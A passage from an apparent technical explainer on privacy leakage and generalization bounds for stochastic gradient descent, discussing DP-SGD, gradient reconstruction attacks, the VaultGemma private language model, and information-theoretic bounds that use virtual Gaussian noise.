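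The result is a lower bound on the ratio of the attacker's root-mean-square error to the error of always guessing the average image. At ε = 8, this bound ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across four image datasets. For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, it was 0.513 at ε = 16, so no attack can reduce the average squared error of guessing the average image by more than 74%. The classifier trained with this much noise was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point below the version without privacy. With an error measure closer to human perception, the bound was 0.588.

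These figures probably understate the protection. Even with no leakage, the method gives a ratio of only 0.87 to 0.91 for pixels, although the true value is 1. Most of the slack that Bourne and Allison could identify comes from assigning the full leakage to every block, which lowers the ratio by 0.10 to 0.33.

In a test of the bound with a strong reconstruction attack, the average error stayed above the calculated minimum, but the errors for some individual images fell below it. Clipping limits the leakage of every record, but the minimum applies to the average error over the population, so it gives no guarantee for a particular photograph.

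### Recovering images from noisy gradients

*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an attacker can recover a face from a gradient with added noise. Each gradient came from a single image and had no cap on its length. The table shows the typical pixel error, as a share of the full brightness range, for different amounts of Gaussian noise. The last column gives the leakage bound, which is 1 divided by twice the noise variance when the gradient variance is 1.

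| Noise variance per coordinate | Typical pixel error | Leakage bound if v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.9% | No limit |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 5,000 nats |
| 0.001 | 6% | 500 nats |
| 0.01 | 19% | 50 nats |
| 0.1 | 35% | 5 nats |

An error of 4% leaves a clear picture. An error of 35% is probably no better than a plain gray image, which would have an error of 29% if all brightness levels were equally common. The errors for the noisy gradients are the lowest reached during each reconstruction, which the researchers found by comparing it with the original. A real attacker could not make that comparison and would usually do somewhat worse.

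These results are consistent with the leakage bound and show that the weaker noise levels were too low to protect a single image. In the running example, averaging divides each record's gradient by 100, so an observer who knows the other 99 records sees the remaining record's gradient with noise equivalent to a variance of 200. For gradients of the same size, that is 2,000 times the variance of the strongest noise in the test.

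The researchers conclude that adding noise alone is not enough to ensure privacy. This is true of the weaker noise levels they tried, but a developer can always add more noise and accept a somewhat worse model. At a variance of 0.01, their attack was only slightly better than the best earlier one, which had an error of about 20%. Attacks may improve, but the leakage bound holds for every possible attack.

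Larger batches also made recovery harder. Without noise, increasing the batch from one image to eight raised the typical error from 0.9% to about 25%. However, averaging doesn't guarantee protection, because a record with an unusually large gradient can still dominate its batch.

Measuring the leakage directly is harder than bounding it. In another 2025 paper, *Real-Time Privacy Risk Measurement with Privacy Tokens for Gradient Leakage*, Meng, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the mutual information between images and gradients that had no added noise. They report that the estimate correlates strongly with the success of attacks. But for one network, the estimate was close to zero before training began, when the attack recovered images most accurately. The method estimates a lower limit on the leakage, so a low value does not show that a gradient is safe to share.

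### VaultGemma

Google used DP-SGD to train a whole language model, which *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes as the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, and its training data come from a collection of 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training took 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

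The noise in a single update is too weak to give this protection. An attacker who knew that a certain update used a sequence could learn up to 1/(2 × 0.614²) = 1.3 nats about that sequence. If the training set was the full 13 trillion tokens, it had about 12.7 billion sequences, and each entered about four updates on average, so the total would be about 5.4 nats. But the attacker does not know which of the 100,000 updates used the sequence, and under Bourne and Allison's formula this uncertainty lowers the bound to about 0.001 nats for the whole run.

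By Fano's inequality, a leakage of 0.001 nats limits an attacker's chance of guessing a ten-digit number that appears in only one sequence to less than 1 in 10,000. The differential privacy guarantee limits that chance to e² × 10⁻¹⁰ + δ, or less than 1 in a billion, because it does not allow rare outputs that reveal the whole number.

The guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people or facts. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For a passage that appears seven times, the standard rule for groups of records gives a weaker guarantee, with ε = 14 and δ of about 0.00002. The guarantee provides practically no protection for a phone number that appears on a hundred different web pages.

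To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about 1 million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, while all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable share. If the samples were random, this result would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 in a million. In 12.7 billion sequences, that could still mean up to 38,000 memorized passages, so the test alone cannot rule out memorization of a particular passage.

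Training with privacy made the model much less capable. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 model, which was trained without privacy. The two models also differ in other ways, so not all of the gap is due to privacy. VaultGemma's developers compare its overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

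Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma also makes more false statements than Gemma models trained without privacy. In a more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned one language model on Wikipedia articles at different levels of privacy and checked its claims about AI topics that were new to it. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, though the drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so the model learned nothing measurable about these topics at ε = 8.

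A model cannot reliably repeat a fact from a single record without revealing something about that record, so limiting what each record can reveal also limits the model's ability to learn facts that appear in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. At the stricter privacy settings, the models did not learn the facts even at the highest frequencies tested.

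## Training without injected noise

Ordinary SGD adds no noise, which corresponds to letting β grow without limit in Langevin training. In the running example (η = 0.01, V = 0.1 and 1,000 parameters), the bound for one update, ηβV/4, is 2.5 nats at β = 10,000, 250 nats at β = 1 million and 25,000 nats at β = 100 million. The logarithmic bound grows more slowly, to 203 nats at β = 1 million and 1,966 nats at β = 100 million, but it also grows without limit.

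The formula diverges because the protection disappears. As with a leaked noise seed, the observer can recover the exact minibatch gradient, which can reveal a whole record. Suppose a model predicts from a weighted sum of a record's entries x plus a constant, and an update uses one record. The gradient for the weights is r·x, where r is the slope of the loss with respect to the sum, and the gradient for the constant is r. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x exactly, unless r is zero. With 100 records in the batch, the observer gets only a weighted sum of the records, which may not be enough to separate them.

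For continuous data, the leakage is typically infinite. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so 1,000 32-bit parameters can hold at most 22,181 nats. This limit is still too high to be useful, because with 10,000 training examples it bounds the gap in the error rate by 1.05, and the gap can never exceed 1. Most models have far more than 1,000 parameters, which makes the bound even larger.

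### The random choice of minibatches

SGD is still random without injected noise, because it picks minibatches at random. This can hide which records an update used, but generally not their contents. For a given training set, an update has a finite number of possible outcomes, one for each possible minibatch. If the data are continuous, another training set usually has entirely different outcomes. For example, if the loss is ½(w − z)², w starts at 0 and each update uses one random record z, the first update moves w by exactly ηz, where η is the learning rate. An observer who knows η can then calculate z.

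Random batches alone are weak protection under differential privacy. If a record enters each batch with 1% probability and an observer can recognize its presence from the exact gradient, δ must be at least 0.01 for a single update. Keeping the batches secret helps DP-SGD because its Gaussian noise makes the distributions of updates with and without the record overlap.

### Minibatch randomness as Gaussian noise

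One way to get a finite bound is to pretend that the randomness of the minibatch is Gaussian. Wang and Mao replace the minibatch gradient with the full-batch gradient G plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance as the real batch noise:

W(t) = W(t-1) − η·G + η·C^(1/2)·N

Here N is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and C is the covariance of the individual gradients across the training set, multiplied by (n−b)/(b(n−1)). The signal is now the variation of G between training sets. The step size cancels, as it does in DP-SGD.

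In the simplest case, the gradient variance is spread evenly over d parameters. The signal then has variance v/n and the noise v/b − v/n, so the ratio between them is b/(n−b) and the leakage of the first update is at most

(d/2)·ln(n/(n−b)) ≈ db/(2n)

The bound does not depend on the size of the gradients, because larger differences between examples strengthen the signal and the noise equally. In the running example with n = 10,000, the bound is 5.0 nats. If the ratio stays the same, one pass of n/b updates adds about d/2 nats for any small batch size, and the bound on the gap in the error rate is about √(d/(4n)). This is 0.16 in the example, but with this n it exceeds 1 for any model with more than 40,000 parameters.

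A more basic problem for larger models is that the noise doesn't cover every direction. The program computes C from n gradients after subtracting their mean, so at most n − 1 directions have noise. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, at least 990,001 directions have none. Wang and Mao's theorem requires C to have positive variance in every direction, and its formula becomes infinite otherwise. Adding a little noise in the missing directions would make it finite, but the result would apply to a different algorithm.

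Researchers also disagree about whether batch noise is close to Gaussian. Some argue that it has heavy tails, so very large deviations are much more common than under a Gaussian. Wang and Mao rely on experiments in which SGD and its Gaussian version reached similar test performance. Those experiments support using the approximation to study generalization, but they provide little evidence about leakage, because the two processes can have nearly the same average loss even when one leaks a few nats and the other leaks infinitely many.

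### Noise added only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a way to use Gaussian noise without changing SGD or assuming anything about the shape of its batch noise. They leave the real run alone and imagine a noisy copy of it, which starts at the same point and follows

W̃(t) = W̃(t-1) − η·g(t) + ε(t)

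The virtual noise ε(t) has variance σ² in each coordinate. The gradient g(t) comes from the real run, so it is evaluated at W(t-1), not W̃(t-1). The noisy copy W̃(t) is therefore the real model W(t) plus the sum of the noise so far, and after T updates that sum has variance Tσ² in each coordinate. The noisy copy is only used in the proof, so nobody has to compute it.

The proof first writes the real model's generalization gap as the noisy copy's gap plus a correction, which is the amount the noise raises training loss minus the amount it raises loss on new data. It then applies Xu and Raginsky's theorem to the noisy copy, whose leakage is finite. Finally, it uses the chain rule to split that leakage across a sequence of Gaussian channels, one for each update.

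These channels differ from those of real Langevin training in one respect. An observer of the noisy copy knows W̃(t-1), but the gradient was computed at W(t-1), which the observer cannot see. The observer therefore cannot predict the mean gradient exactly. Let Γ(t) be the average squared change in the mean gradient when the accumulated noise moves the parameters. The result is

I(S; W̃(T)) ≤ Σ (2η²/σ²)·(V(t) + Γ(t))

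This bound has a factor of 2 where the earlier bound for one update had ½, because the proof compares two independent runs and splits their difference into several parts.

V(t) is the average squared distance of the minibatch gradient from the mean gradient over the population. In the first pass over the data, this is the usual variance. In later passes the parameters have adapted to the training examples, so V(t) also includes a systematic difference between training and population gradients. Neu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound harder to interpret.

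The step sizes and the virtual noise must not depend on the data. But since the bound holds for every fixed σ, a researcher can look for the best value without retraining. With SGLD, a developer has to choose the noise before training, and that noise affects the model.

### Choosing the amount of virtual noise

More virtual noise reduces the leakage of the noisy copy but moves it farther from the real model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, start from a later version of the bound by Ziqiao Wang and Yongyi Mao, which replaces V + Γ with the overall variance of the gradient and has a smaller constant. If that variance is V at every step, the bound on the gap is approximately

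√(R²Tη²V/(nσ²)) + (Tσ²/2)·h

where h is the total curvature of the training loss at the final model, summed over all parameters, minus the total curvature of the expected loss on new data. The gradient at the final model drops out because the noise averages to zero.

The table uses one pass of the running example (T = 100, n = 10,000), a loss between 0 and 1, and h = 100, which corresponds to an average difference of 0.1 per parameter.

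| Virtual noise σ per update | Leakage term | Correction | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 0.0014 | 0.112 | 0.010 | 0.122 |
| 0.0025 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.125 | 0.157 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.500 | 0.516 |

The best σ makes the correction half as large as the leakage term. At this σ, the bound is proportional to the cube root of h, so reducing h tenfold would lower the bound from 0.094 to about 0.044.

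The bound grows faster with training time than the one for real Langevin noise. At the best σ it is proportional to T^(2/3) instead of √T, and after 50 passes it reaches 1.28, compared with 0.79 for SGLD at β = 10,000. The virtual noise never affects the gradients, so they can't counteract it as they do in real Langevin training on a curved loss, and the distance between the noisy copy and the real model keeps growing.

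For losses whose gradient changes at a limited rate, Neu and colleagues work out how fast their bound shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. With small batches, one pass and a step size proportional to 1/n, the bound falls like n^(−1/3). With √n updates, batches of about √n examples and a step size of 1/√n, it falls like 1/√n. In both cases the step sizes add up to a constant that doesn't depend on n. With the classic combination of small batches and a step size of 1/√n, the bound doesn't shrink at all, although other methods give a 1/√n rate for convex losses.

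Neu and colleagues doubt that experiments could easily confirm that gradient variance and sensitivity to noise are the right quantities. They also acknowledge that they do not explain why SGD would find models for which these quantities are small.

### Why virtual noise gives no privacy

A small leakage for W̃(T) does not imply a small leakage for W(T), the model that the developer publishes. An attacker works with the exact parameters, without the virtual noise. If a hospital publishes both the initial model and the model after one noiseless update on a single patient, the attack at the start of this section recovers the patient's record, whatever σ a researcher uses to bound the generalization gap.

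The developer could publish W̃(T) instead, but the published weights would then contain the noise, which would make the model worse. The bound on the gap contains only the difference between two curvatures, whereas the published model's loss depends on the full curvature. If the curvatures on new data add up to 1,000, noise with σ = 0.0025 raises the expected loss by about 0.31 after one pass, ten times the correction in the table. A guarantee for every record would also require a limit on how far one record can move the final model.

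### Adapting the virtual noise to the run

Fixing the virtual noise in advance is restrictive because the size and direction of gradients change during training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the covariance of the noise at each update depend on earlier parameters, minibatches and gradients, but not on the current minibatch. The noise is then Gaussian given that history, which is enough for the calculation within one update.

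Adding up the updates is harder. The leakage calculation compares the noisy copy with a reference distribution that cannot use the training data, but the history that sets the noise does depend on those data. If the true covariance is Q and the reference uses Q′, the update adds an extra cost of

½·[tr(Q′⁻¹Q) − d + ln(det Q′/det Q)]

nats, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the price of letting the size of the noise carry information, as in the earlier program that doubled its noise for one patient.

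With 1,000 parameters and equal noise in every direction, a true variance 10% above the reference adds 2.3 nats per update, almost as much as the bound of 2.5 nats in the running example. A 1% mismatch adds only 0.025 nats. The increase is proportional to the number of parameters, so with a billion of them even a 1% mismatch would add about 25,000 nats per update.

The extra term in the bound disappears if the covariance is fixed, comes from public randomness or can be computed from the noisy copy. For other cases, Partohaghighi suggests setting the reference covariance with a second, imaginary run on independent data. The term is then small only if the rule for choosing the noise gives similar results on different datasets. The theorem allows adaptive noise but does not show that such noise improves the bound. The paper proposes ways to estimate each term but reports no measurements.

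### Using flat directions

Peng and colleagues found that earlier bounds could change in the wrong direction as batch size changed. When they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, smaller batches reduced the generalization gap but increased the bound. Smaller batches make the gradients more variable, which raises the leakage term, but they also tend to lead SGD to flatter parts of the loss, where the model generalizes better.

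The proof shifts the final model before adding virtual noise. The shift can depend on anything in the run, including the training data. It moves the model toward where an average run would have ended, which leaves less information about the data for the noise to hide. Each shift also changes the loss, and the bound counts this change as another correction, so the best shifts are along flat directions, where the loss has little curvature. Suppose a model differs from the average by 0.1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01. Near a minimum, removing the first difference changes the loss by 0.5, but removing the second changes it by only 0.00005. The bound is therefore small if models trained on different data differ mainly in flat directions.

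To test this, they trained six ResNet-18 models at each setting. The bound now followed the gap correctly as batch size and learning rate changed, and was only a few percentage points above the true gap. Earlier bounds were more than a thousand times too large, but much of the improvement may come from a form of circular reasoning.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) describe the problem in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. If a proof replaces the trained model with fixed parameters that don't depend on the data, these parameters have zero leakage and zero generalization gap. The correction for the replacement then equals the gap that the proof was meant to bound.

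In Peng and colleagues' tests of batch size and learning rate, the shift was close to this extreme. They put so much weight on reducing the leakage term (λ = 10⁹ in their formula) that the shift removed nearly all the dependence on the training data. They report that the information terms almost vanished and that the correction for the shift made up most of the bound. They estimated this correction with gradients from held-out data. The close match therefore mainly shows that held-out data can be used to estimate the gap, and is weak evidence that low leakage explains it. The method also cannot certify a model from its training data alone.

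### Convex problems where the bounds fail

The main result of Haghifam and colleagues is that gradient descent generalizes well on some simple problems where this cannot be shown with bounds based on information. They consider convex losses with limited slope and parameters confined to a ball. On such problems, about n² full-batch updates with a suitable step size bring gradient descent within a constant times 1/√n of the lowest possible expected loss. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate.

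In one example, each record z is a list of 2n² numbers, all zero except for a single 1 in a random position. The loss is −⟨w, z⟩, the negative dot product of the parameters w and the record. Gradient descent starts with all parameters at zero and increases exactly those whose positions hold a 1 in some training record. An observer who is given n pairs of candidate records, each with one used in training and one not, checks which parameters are nonzero. With a probability of about 37%, all 2n candidates have their 1s in different positions, and the observer identifies every training record.

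The conditional mutual information is therefore at least about 0.37·n·ln 2 nats. This makes their version of the bound for this class of problems at least 1.4 for any large n, while the true gap is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Bounds that treat each example separately, or that use only the model's losses, also do not shrink as n grows in this example.

Haghifam and colleagues built a second example to show that adding Gaussian noise to the final model does not solve the problem. The records in this example are lists of coin flips, and the number of parameters grows exponentially with n. Gradient descent gives a distinctive value to every position where all n training records have a zero, and the pattern of these positions reveals which records it used.

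For n = 20, their formulas give about 629 million parameters and a distinctive value of size 0.005. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per parameter would have a squared length of about 15,700, but the parameters must stay in a ball of radius 1. Reducing the squared length to 0.01 would require noise about 1,250 times weaker, which would leave the pattern easy to see. They prove that for large n, every noise level either leaves too much information or changes the loss too much. The bound stays above a fixed constant even if the researcher chooses the best σ with full knowledge of the problem, while the true gap falls like 1/√n.

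The proof covers noise of equal strength in every direction. It counts the changes in training loss and expected loss separately, as absolute values, to prevent circular reasoning. The loss in the second example also has sharp corners, and the proof does not establish whether Gaussian noise fails in the same way for smooth losses. The examples are worst cases, so they do not show that the bounds must fail for a typical neural network.

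Peng and colleagues recover the 1/√n rate by using a shift in place of Gaussian noise. For each training example, they replace the final model with its average over all possible values of that example, holding the others fixed. The replacement contains no information about the example beyond what the others reveal, so the leakage term is zero. The correction depends on how far the model moves when one example changes, which is its stability. For T updates with step size η and slopes of at most L, they bound the gap by

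8L²·(η√T + ηT/n)

When T is proportional to n² and η to n^(−3/2), both terms shrink like 1/√n. The formula is twice a bound that earlier researchers proved from stability without information theory, and the guarantee still comes entirely from stability.
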